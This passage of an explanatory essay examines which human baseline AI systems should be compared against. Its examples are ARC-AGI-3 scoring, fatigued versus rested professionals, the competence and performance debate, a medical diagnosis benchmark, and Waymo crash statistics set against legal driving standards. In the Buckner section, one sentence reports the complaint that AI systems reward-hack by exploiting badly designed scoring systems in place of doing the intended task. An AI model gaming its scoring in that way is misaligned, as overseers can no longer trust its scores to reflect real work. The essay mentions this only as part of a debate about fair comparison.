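But the average participant may not have tried very hard. People had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each success, so they had a financial reason to skip difficult puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* also suggests that some puzzles have several defensible answers. The 53% figure is a better estimate of average human performance than 100%, but it could understate what an average person can do.

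### Version 3 and the move to the median

Version 3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, reports that ten members of the public tried each game for the first time at a testing centre in San Francisco. The organisers again required that at least two of them complete every level. They say humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true in the same sense as for version 2.

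The score depends on how many actions the player needs. An action is a move that affects the game, and thinking is free. For each level, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the machine's number of actions. Then

level score = (*h* / *a*)².

Squaring heavily penalises a machine that tries things at random until something works. If it needs twice as many actions as the human baseline, it gets 25%, and if it needs ten times as many, it gets 1%. A level it doesn't finish scores zero. The combined score weights each level by its number, so later levels count for more.

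At launch in March 2026, the baseline *h* came from the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April ARC Prize changed it to the "upper median" of the players who completed the level. ARC Prize ranks these players from fewest actions to most and takes the middle one, or, if two are in the middle, the one who used more actions. The baseline therefore comes from the third player whether four or five completed the level.

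Suppose six of the ten people complete a level, in 10, 12, 17, 20, 26 and 40 actions, and the other four give up. A machine completes it in 30 actions.

| Human baseline | Actions | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best player | 12 | (12/30)² = 16% |
| Upper median of the six who finished | 20 | (20/30)² = 44% |
| Upper median of all ten | 40 | Above 100% |

The last row uses an unofficial rule that counts the people who gave up as slower than everyone who finished, so the upper-median player is the sixth of ten. The machine falls well short of the official baseline, yet only five of the ten people did better than it. The official median represents a better player than the word "median" suggests, because it leaves out everyone who failed.

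ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for changing the rules. One was luck. In at least one level, an early choice that the player had to make without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, and with such a demanding baseline that choice could dominate the score. The other was that people who beat the baseline easily on most levels could still score below 100% overall, because a level could earn no more than 100% and one bad level pulled the average down. The organisers raised the maximum for a level to 115%, though a whole game still can't score more than 100%. (The formula printed in the paper caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the text gives the limit as 115%.)

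The argument about luck is good, and it applies to best human scores in general. Finishing second out of ten on a single level takes some luck as well as skill. A baseline that used the second-best result on every level would also be a composite, possibly with a different lucky person on each level.

In the hardest games, however, the change does not alter the baseline on the last level, because when only two or three people finish a level, the upper median is still the second-best player. Only two or three people finished the final level in five of the 25 public games, and final levels carry the most weight. In the easiest public game, which all ten people completed, the baseline moved from the second-best player to the sixth-best.

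ARC Prize put the overall effect at about half a percentage point for both humans and machines. The models tested at launch scored so low that they remained far below human level.

| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Opus 4.6 went from third place to first. GPT-5.4's score fell. The new rules can't explain that drop, because the upper median is never a stricter baseline than the second-best player, but rounding or a new set of runs may. A ranking based on differences of a few tenths of a point means little.

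### The average player and GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize published the results of 342 attempts at the 25 public games but no average human score. Players completed the whole game in 145 of those attempts (42%). Players who stopped early still get partial credit for the levels they finished, up to a limit set by the weights. In five of the public games, the results cover exactly ten attempts, so this limit is easy to calculate for every player, and it averages 67%. The average person's score on those five games must be lower, because many players needed more actions than the baseline. The games used to test AI models are harder, so the average human score on them is probably lower still.

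In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on those harder games, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

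Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness may already match or beat the average person, because the average first-time player probably scores less than 67% even on the easier games. If a typical person scored 100%, 62.7% would be clearly below human level.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter seems closer to the right conditions for comparing Astra with people. The human players had no scratch pad, but they kept their train of thought between moves.

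The format of the game matters too. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The model had scored 13% under the official conditions, which presented each screen as a grid of numbers. Its score rose to 47% when the researchers showed it pictures, as human players had seen. With their own harness, which let the model look back at any earlier screen, it reached 99%, and the choice between pictures and numbers then made little difference. ARC Prize doesn't accept results on the public games as evidence of progress towards AGI, because developers can study those games in advance. The experiment still suggests that a low score can reflect how a model receives the game as well as how well it reasons.

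With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concludes that Astra surpassed human parity in action efficiency. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real situations lack.

The parity is with the median of the people who finished each level. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes a "best first-run playthrough", which takes the fewest actions anyone needed on each level and so can combine different players. The organisers track this composite human but don't use it in the score. If Astra beat it on every level, it would be superhuman compared with the roughly ten people who tried each game, but a composite of a hundred new players would probably be harder to beat.

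## The rested expert as the standard

The rested-expert standard is the performance of an ordinary member of the profession working in better conditions. That person may still perform far below the profession's best member, who sets the best-human standard.

Suppose a doctor misreads 2% of scans when rested and 4% when tired, and is tired half the time. The doctor's overall error rate is 3%. A machine with an error rate of 2.5% makes fewer errors than the doctor does under ordinary working conditions, but more than the doctor does when rested.

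| Who reads the scans | Errors per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| The doctor, always tired | 40 |
| The doctor as found | 30 |
| The machine | 25 |
| The doctor when rested, the machine when the doctor is tired | 22.5 |
| The doctor, always rested | 20 |

The winner depends on how often the doctor is tired. If the error rate is *r* when rested and *d* when tired, and the doctor is tired for a share *q* of the time, the doctor as found has an error rate of *r* + *q*(*d* − *r*). With these figures, the doctor and the machine tie when *q* is one quarter. A hospital that changed its rota so that the doctor was tired less often than that would put the doctor ahead again, without anyone getting better at reading scans. (This assumes that the scans are equally hard whenever the doctor reads them.)

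### What lost sleep does

Tired people can perform much worse than rested people. In *Moderate sleep deprivation produces impairments in cognitive and motor performance*, Williamson and Feyer (2000) tested 39 people, mostly transport workers, during 28 hours without sleep and also after measured doses of alcohol. After 17 to 19 hours awake, between 10:30 pm and 1 am, they did as badly on some tests as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, or worse. Someone who gets up at 6 am has been awake for 17 hours by 11 pm. Responses on some tests were up to 50% slower. After longer without sleep, performance fell to the level measured at 0.1% alcohol.

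Driving studies support this. *Effects of stimulant drugs on actual and simulated driving*, a review of four experiments, reports that drivers on a real road weaved more after a sleepless night, by about as much as with 0.08% alcohol. Many of the drives ended early because of fatigue, so the figure may leave out some of the worst driving. In a simulator experiment, *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, sleep loss slowed braking and lane-changing reactions by 0.63 seconds and alcohol slowed them by 0.12. Coffee made the tired drivers feel less impaired, but their driving kept getting worse. Researchers who want a rested human baseline should therefore record how long people slept, not just ask whether they feel fine.

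The comparison with alcohol has limits. In *Sleep Deprivation Does Not Mimic Alcohol Intoxication on Field Sobriety Testing* (2015), Citek, Elmont and colleagues tested 29 adults after a full night's rest and again after at least 24 hours awake. They concluded that tired people don't look drunk on police roadside tests. How much tiredness matters depends on the task. In a report for the Australian government, Williamson, Feyer and colleagues cautioned that researchers still had to establish how such test results relate to the risk of a crash.

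### Interns on shorter shifts

*Effect of reducing interns' work hours on serious medical errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) reports a hospital trial that measured errors in real work under two schedules for intensive care interns, who are doctors in their first year of training. Every other shift on the traditional schedule lasted 24 hours or more, while the new schedule had no shifts that long. According to AHRQ (2004), a US government health research agency, the new schedule also cut the working week by roughly 20 hours, from about 80, and the interns were encouraged to nap before night shifts.

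The trial counted serious errors, meaning those that harmed a patient or could easily have done so. The rates in amednews (2004) are per 1,000 patient-days, where a patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day.

| Type of serious error | Shorter schedule | Traditional schedule | Traditional rate ÷ shorter rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | 3.3 | 18.6 | 5.6 |
| Procedural | 6.6 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
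| Medication | 82.5 | 99.7 | 1.2 |
| Other | 7.7 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| All | 100.1 | 136.0 | 1.4 |

The interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule. Medication errors were about a fifth more common, and diagnostic errors were more than five times as common. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a machine that makes diagnoses could look much better when compared with tired doctors than with rested ones. Diagnostic errors were fairly rare, though, so the fivefold difference is much less certain than the 36% overall increase.

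On both schedules, colleagues or the interns themselves caught about half the errors in time. Uncaught errors fell from 65.7 to 45.1 per 1,000 patient-days, so the unit's checks didn't make up for the interns' tiredness.

Even the interns on the shorter schedule weren't rested experts. They were still learning, and 60 hours is a long week. The trial also changed shift length, total hours and naps all at once, so it can't isolate the effect of sleep. But it was randomised, which makes it better evidence than most of what we have about tired professionals.

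### Attention and breaks

Even people who start out rested can get worse at a task if it wears them out. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals during long watches. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps and report the occasional double step. Within the first half-hour of a two-hour session, they began to miss more double steps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it affects well-rested people too. A human baseline from a ten-minute session may therefore overstate how well people do a job that consists of watching a screen all afternoon.

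The most famous study of breaks is much less reliable. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, then about 65% again after a meal break. Many people took this as proof that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

Critics found other explanations. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) pointed out that the cases didn't come up in random order, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who lose more often, tended to be last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account. Glöckner (2016) noted that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will finish the session with a run of refusals, even if the judge is neither tired nor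 hungry. These objections are strong enough that the study shouldn't be used to estimate how much fatigue harms judges' performance. The study also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows which rulings were right.

### Competence and performance

Someone who can read a scan still knows how after a night without sleep. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a person knows, from performance, which is what the person does with that knowledge on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows that the word is "swam". The same speaker may get lost in a long sentence with several nested clauses because of limited memory rather than ignorance of grammar.

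Testing people when they are rested brings their performance closer to their competence, but doesn't make the two equal. A rested accountant who knows how to multiply two ten-digit numbers will probably fail to do it mentally, but will usually succeed with pencil and paper. Whether such multiplication counts as a human ability therefore depends on whether the test allows paper.

Any human score therefore measures performance under particular conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people do on the first ARC-AGI puzzles, warns that its averages could have been different with other pay, more time pressure or a broader group of people. It describes them as what a paid internet worker will typically do at a given rate of pay. It suggests that competence, meaning whether any human could solve the puzzle in principle, might be a more durable measure. But that would also change whose performance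 is measured, from the typical worker to the composite human.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Psychologists who study babies and animals have learned to take it seriously. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall.

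Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison fairer, all with examples from image recognition:

- **Give the machine a human limitation.** Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mistake a cat for a dog while people see no difference. When researchers made the programs look through a simulated retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
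- **Give people a machine's limitation.** Some programs labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each a suitable version of the task.** People's ability to recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph collapses suddenly below a certain size, whereas the programs' accuracy had seemed to decline gradually. But the researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. With pieces chosen by testing the programs, the programs' accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

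These programs are now old, but the method still applies, and it doesn't always favour the machine. Firestone also describes nine image-recognition networks that did little better than guessing at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The networks had enough visual detail, and they and the people chose between the same two answers, so he concludes that the difference was real.

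### Do critics imagine a better human than exists?

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Buckner (2021) argues that critics of AI compare machines with an inflated picture of human ability, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". People imagine that they reason calmly, know their own motives and don't depend on help from their surroundings, and then mark machines down for falling short of this.

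Buckner answers the complaint that neural networks can't explain their decisions by citing experiments on "choice blindness". People choose between two options, the experimenter secretly hands them the one they rejected, and most of them readily explain why they chose it. Critics also complain that AI systems "reward-hack", or exploit a badly designed scoring system instead of doing the intended task. Buckner replies that people playing the video game *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues because each one earned a few points.

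These examples show that people share the faults, but not that they have them to the same degree. A doctor may invent some reasons afterwards and still explain a diagnosis better than a neural network does. We would need to measure both to find out. Buckner is right, though, that a critic can't assume how well people perform.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to ignore people's grammatical slips as mere performance while counting a model's as evidence of incompetence. Suppose a person and a model both get 93% on a grammar test. A critic who excuses the person's errors as slips, but none of the model's, is comparing 100% with 93%. It would be fairer to compare the raw scores or to check both sets of errors for slips.

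Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, identify two related biases. "Auxiliary oversight" is assuming that a model failed because it lacks the ability being tested, when something else caused the failure. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is assuming that a model isn't really competent because it solves a problem differently from people. They argue that a model can add if it has a general method that works on new numbers, even one no human uses, but not if it has only memorised a huge table of sums.

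Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. That definition could excuse almost any failure, because a model's defenders can always say the conditions weren't ideal. To make the excuse convincing, the defenders should name what got in the way, remove it and show that the model then succeeds. Millière and Rathkopf want this kind of evidence and suggest also looking for it in the model's internal workings.

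An idealised human is nevertheless the right standard for some purposes. Buckner himself allows that there may be good reasons to demand more from AI systems than from people. Ng's engineers, for example, want to know how low the error rate can go, and a careful, rested expert gives a better idea of that than a tired one. A hospital might be able to get a rested expert by changing its rota, which would be a real alternative to buying the machine. Regulators of automated cars have also used a model of an attentive driver as a standard. Still, a machine that falls short of the ideal may well be better than the people now doing the job.

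Collins (2024) makes the opposite complaint in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, arguing that the people in AI comparisons are often mediocre. One of his examples is a study that took 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum and compared ChatGPT's answers with those physicians had posted there. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers and 22% of the physicians' to be good or very good. A doctor replying to a stranger on a forum probably takes less care than one replying to a patient. Collins and Buckner can both be right, since critics may imagine people at their best while researchers test them well below their best.

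### What does "rested" mean for a machine?

Language models don't need sleep, but their scores also depend on test conditions, such as the wording of the question. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment by Hu and Frank, who tested whether models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than checking which one it assigned a higher probability. A model could apparently distinguish the two sentences and still answer a question about them wrongly.

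Practice also affects performance. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with clauses inside other clauses, where the verb has to agree with a noun much earlier in the sentence. People did better. But as Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

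The examples may have taught the models something new, just as the training may have taught the people something. Even so, Lampinen's result shows that the original comparison couldn't support the conclusion that people were better at this kind of grammar.

For a model, the closest thing to rest is time to work through a question. Many models can now write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers can control how much they write. Limiting a model to a quick answer is a bit like testing a student who isn't allowed to write anything down. In a 2025 experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, the same model scored higher on difficult mathematics and science questions when it could write out more steps.

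In 2023 the linguist Roni Katzir argued against applying Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reports his view that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. A person who misreads a sentence can recover with more time, he argued, but "further time and resources are of no use" to a model. That was reasonable for models that answered immediately, but it isn't true of models that improve when given longer. Even so, if a model still fails after plenty of time, clear instructions and several examples, that is good evidence that it lacks the ability.

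Retries are harder to judge. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. The extra attempts are useful if someone can easily recognise a correct answer, as with a program that either runs or crashes, but much less useful for a diagnosis. In 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI test after making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. This cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while a person can solve one for around $5.

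*Just aware enough* (2026) discusses a definition by Harding and Sharadin, who say a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". One success in 20 attempts isn't reliable, unless the appropriate conditions include 20 attempts and a way to pick the best. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) avoids this problem by counting a single attempt for both people and machines. The paper acknowledges that it didn't test the models' higher-effort settings and that other prompts might have improved performance.

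A simple rule would be to compare a model with default settings and an ordinary user's prompt to a person on an ordinary working day, and a carefully tuned model to a rested expert. Mixing these conditions can reverse the result. Suppose the machine from the earlier example has an error rate of 4% with default settings and 2.5% after tuning, while the doctor has an error rate of 3% on an ordinary working day and 2% when rested. The doctor has the lower error rate in both matched comparisons, but a developer who compared the tuned machine to the doctor on an ordinary working day would report that the machine had the lower error rate.

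### Doctors without their usual resources

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft paper (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), reports a result with a mismatch of this kind. It turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive benchmark. The doctor or AI system starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. Another AI model, which has the full case file, supplies the findings. The benchmark records whether the final diagnosis is right and how much the visits and tests would have cost.

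| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, on average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Microsoft's system, using o3 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Microsoft's system, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best of the physicians got 41%. The physicians answered only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. This difference didn't help the AI systems, because they tended to do better on those 56.

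The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but all of them were generalists who in practice would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. They also worked without their usual tools, because they were not allowed to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They could take as long as they liked over a case, but they had some reason to hurry because the researchers asked them to complete as many as possible during the study. On average they did 36 cases at 11.8 minutes each, or about seven hours of work.

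Nori and colleagues had a good reason for the ban, since the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But a ban on looking things up handicaps a person much more than a language model, which has learned from far more medical text than anyone could remember. Microsoft's system also had one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenged the leading diagnosis and another who watched the costs. The machine therefore had simulated colleagues, while the physicians had no real ones. (This explains little of its lead in accuracy, because o3 scored nearly as well without the panel.)

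No one knows how much the lack of books and colleagues lowered the physicians' scores. If having them had doubled the physicians' accuracy, they would have averaged 40%, half the system's score. The system would probably still beat a typical generalist on cases like these, which matters in places where no specialist is available. How it would perform against a rested specialist or a hospital team is unknown. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or with a whole team.

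They also point out that none of the patients was healthy or had a minor complaint, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. A doctor who expects common illnesses will usually be right in an ordinary clinic but wrong on cases that a journal chose because they were unusual. A fairer repeat would use unpublished cases, so the doctors could search freely, and would include some patients with little or nothing wrong with them.

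## Driving, where regulators had to choose a standard

Before driverless cars can carry the public, someone has to decide how well they must drive. The easiest human baseline to find is the average crash rate, the number of vehicles that crash divided by total miles driven. In the US in 2022, police reported 10.5 million crashed vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 3.3 per million miles, according to figures cited by Waymo, a robotaxi company.

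At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have a police-reported crash about once every 25 years. In any one year, roughly 96% of such drivers have none, so the median driver has a perfect record that no car could beat. The remaining option is the mean, which depends heavily on a small amount of very bad driving.

Suppose sober, attentive people drive 95% of all miles and have 2 crashes per million miles. Drunk, tired or distracted people drive the other 5% and have 20 crashes per million miles. The average is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9. A car 10% safer than average would have 2.6 crashes per million miles, which is 30% more than the attentive drivers. To match them, its crash rate would have to be 31% below average.

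### Whose crashes to count

Waymo mainly compares its cars with all drivers in the areas where it operates, including drunk drivers, because it wants to know how its cars change the status quo. This is the right baseline for estimating how many crashes a city would avoid if robotaxis replaced a representative share of its traffic.

A stricter comparison uses only people who drive recent cars. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles. These figures imply that people in newer cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer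 injury claims than drivers overall. Newer cars have better safety features, but their owners may also be more careful, so the difference may reflect both the cars and the drivers.

A third candidate is a sober driver who always pays attention. Nobody can look up this driver's crash rate, because that would require knowing how many miles people drive while fully attentive. Waymo therefore built a model of such a driver to use in simulations.

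### A driver who never looks away

The model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". A conflict here is a situation that will end in a crash unless somebody reacts.

The main difficulty in building it was measuring response time. In a laboratory, a light comes on and the researcher starts a stopwatch. On the road, a car ahead may gradually slow down or drift out of its lane, and it isn't obvious when to start the clock. The solution, described in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), is to start it when the driver first sees something surprising. The driver then gathers evidence until it's clear that a response is necessary.

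*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how Waymo turned this into numbers. The researchers took data on people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began and fitted a straight line,

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time,

where ramp-up time is roughly how long the surprising evidence takes to build up. With invented values of *a* = 0.5 seconds and *b* = 0.4, a driver would respond in 0.7 seconds to a hazard that takes half a second to become obvious (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), and in 1.7 seconds to one that takes three seconds. At 30 mph, the extra second costs 13 metres. Reducing *a* makes the model respond faster, which is similar to choosing a higher percentile of human drivers. Waymo can therefore set the standard as high or as low as it likes.

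NIEON is an extreme version of the rested expert in its constant attention. Kusano et al. (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, say that real drivers can't achieve this, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes. But its response times come from ordinary people who happened to be watching the road, not from racing drivers.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and two other Waymo researchers (2026) tested the company's system against the NIEON model in simulations of real fatal crashes. Both had to respond to somebody else's dangerous behaviour. In 16 conflicts, NIEON avoided ten collisions (63%), made five less severe and failed to help in one. It reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's system reduced it by 93%, which left less than half as much risk as NIEON did.

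Waymo reports on its safety page that its system avoided 82% of collisions when responding to another driver in simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. That figure apparently comes from a different set of conflicts, since 13 out of 16 would be 81%, so comparing the two on injury risk is safer.

This is stronger evidence than beating the average driver, but it comes from a company testing its own product against its own model, on very few crashes. It also covers only the response once a conflict has begun. Good drivers avoid many conflicts, for example by slowing down near a school. Waymo reports that its system avoided every simulated crash in Chandler when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict.

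### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company calculated the figures itself, but the crash counts come from reports that US regulators require, and anyone can download the data.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
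|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically useful comparison of fatal crashes alone.

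For the human figures, Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used, which excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas. It also assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so it multiplies the human injury-crash rate by 1/0.68, or 1.47. Without that correction, Waymo's 82% lead on injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two rows for underreporting, so they may understate human crash rates.

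Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but it would look twice as bad if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. In a preprint, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that only 22% were crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Teoh and colleagues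 relied on Waymo for the mileage, and their judgements were subjective, but they reached a similar conclusion by a different method.

The gap varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The two sets of researchers also disagree about how often people crash. Waymo's human baseline is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.33 and 1.27. In Phoenix, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for the whole difference (1.33 × 1.47 = 1.96). In San Francisco, it would raise the lower figure only to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gave extra weight to the districts its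 cars used most. Both baselines describe "the average driver in San Francisco", but Waymo's is about five times as high. Waymo's is fairer if the districts its cars used most are more dangerous to drive in, but it also depends more on the company's modelling.

Critics also point out that about half of the Waymo cars in the police-reportable crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo has a good answer, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The results also don't carry over to other companies. As IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

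Without mileage data, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports. If intersection crashes fall faster than crashes in general, they make up a smaller share of the total. The mix can show which crashes driverless cars are relatively good at avoiding, but not whether they crash less often than people do.

Teoh and colleagues also say that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a car "safe", because the human rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. They accept comparing a car either with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive. An 82% reduction in injury crashes would put Waymo ahead of sober, attentive drivers too, unless those drivers' rate is also at least 82% below average. Their rate is unlikely to be that low, since other people still run into them, but nobody has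 measured it.

### What the law requires

British law uses a higher standard than the average driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, describes how this wording came about. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered three standards:

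- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The government chose the first option. It argues that this standard is higher than the average, because the average includes drivers who are impaired or distracted, and drivers who can drive well but don't always take care.

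The draft sets a minimum standard "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The Department's reasons are that nobody has defined a higher standard and that requiring one would go beyond the international rules and delay the safety benefits.

The phrase has no agreed definition either. Britain already uses it as a legal benchmark for human driving. The Dutch vehicle authority, in its work on automated lane keeping, takes it to mean someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, who is closer to an expert. Participants in workshops that the Department commissioned found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving test instead.

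The Department decided to test behaviour, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, and set no numerical target. It expects early British fleets to be too small to produce statistically meaningful crash rates. If people have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, as the American figures suggest, a fleet that is 10% safer would need to drive about 1.6 billion miles before the difference was likely to be statistically significant. That would take nearly eight years for Waymo's fleet, which according to Waymo (2026) drives more than four million miles a week. If a fleet were much safer than people, the difference could become significant far sooner.

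The draft says that if developers use human data to show that a car is safe, the data should sufficiently represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". A comparison with all drivers, like Waymo's, wouldn't meet that requirement by itself.

The British principles are still a draft. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA), the consultation ran until 9 September 2026 and the final version should go to Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027.

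The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which sets vehicle rules for many countries, uses almost the same words. Its Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" driver could, and provides two computer models of that driver. In one, the driver reacts when measures such as the time to collision fall below set thresholds. (If you are closing at 10 metres per second on a car 20 metres ahead, the time to collision is two seconds.) The models help to sort dangerous situations into preventable and unpreventable ones. If the simulated driver could have avoided a crash, the automated system should too.

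A slow or careless driver model would make the test too easy, because more crashes would count as unpreventable. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) examines how competent and careful the models really are. Research on such models has found weaknesses in how they represent drivers and in the data and methods used to check them. A regulator can therefore choose a sensible human standard and still test cars against a model that represents it poorly.

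UNECE has since extended its rules beyond lane keeping to fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the new regulation, number 185, on 24 June 2026 and that it should come into force in early 2027. The regulation keeps the competent and careful driver as the minimum standard and requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and monitor how their vehicles perform after release.

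### Is slightly better than average good enough?

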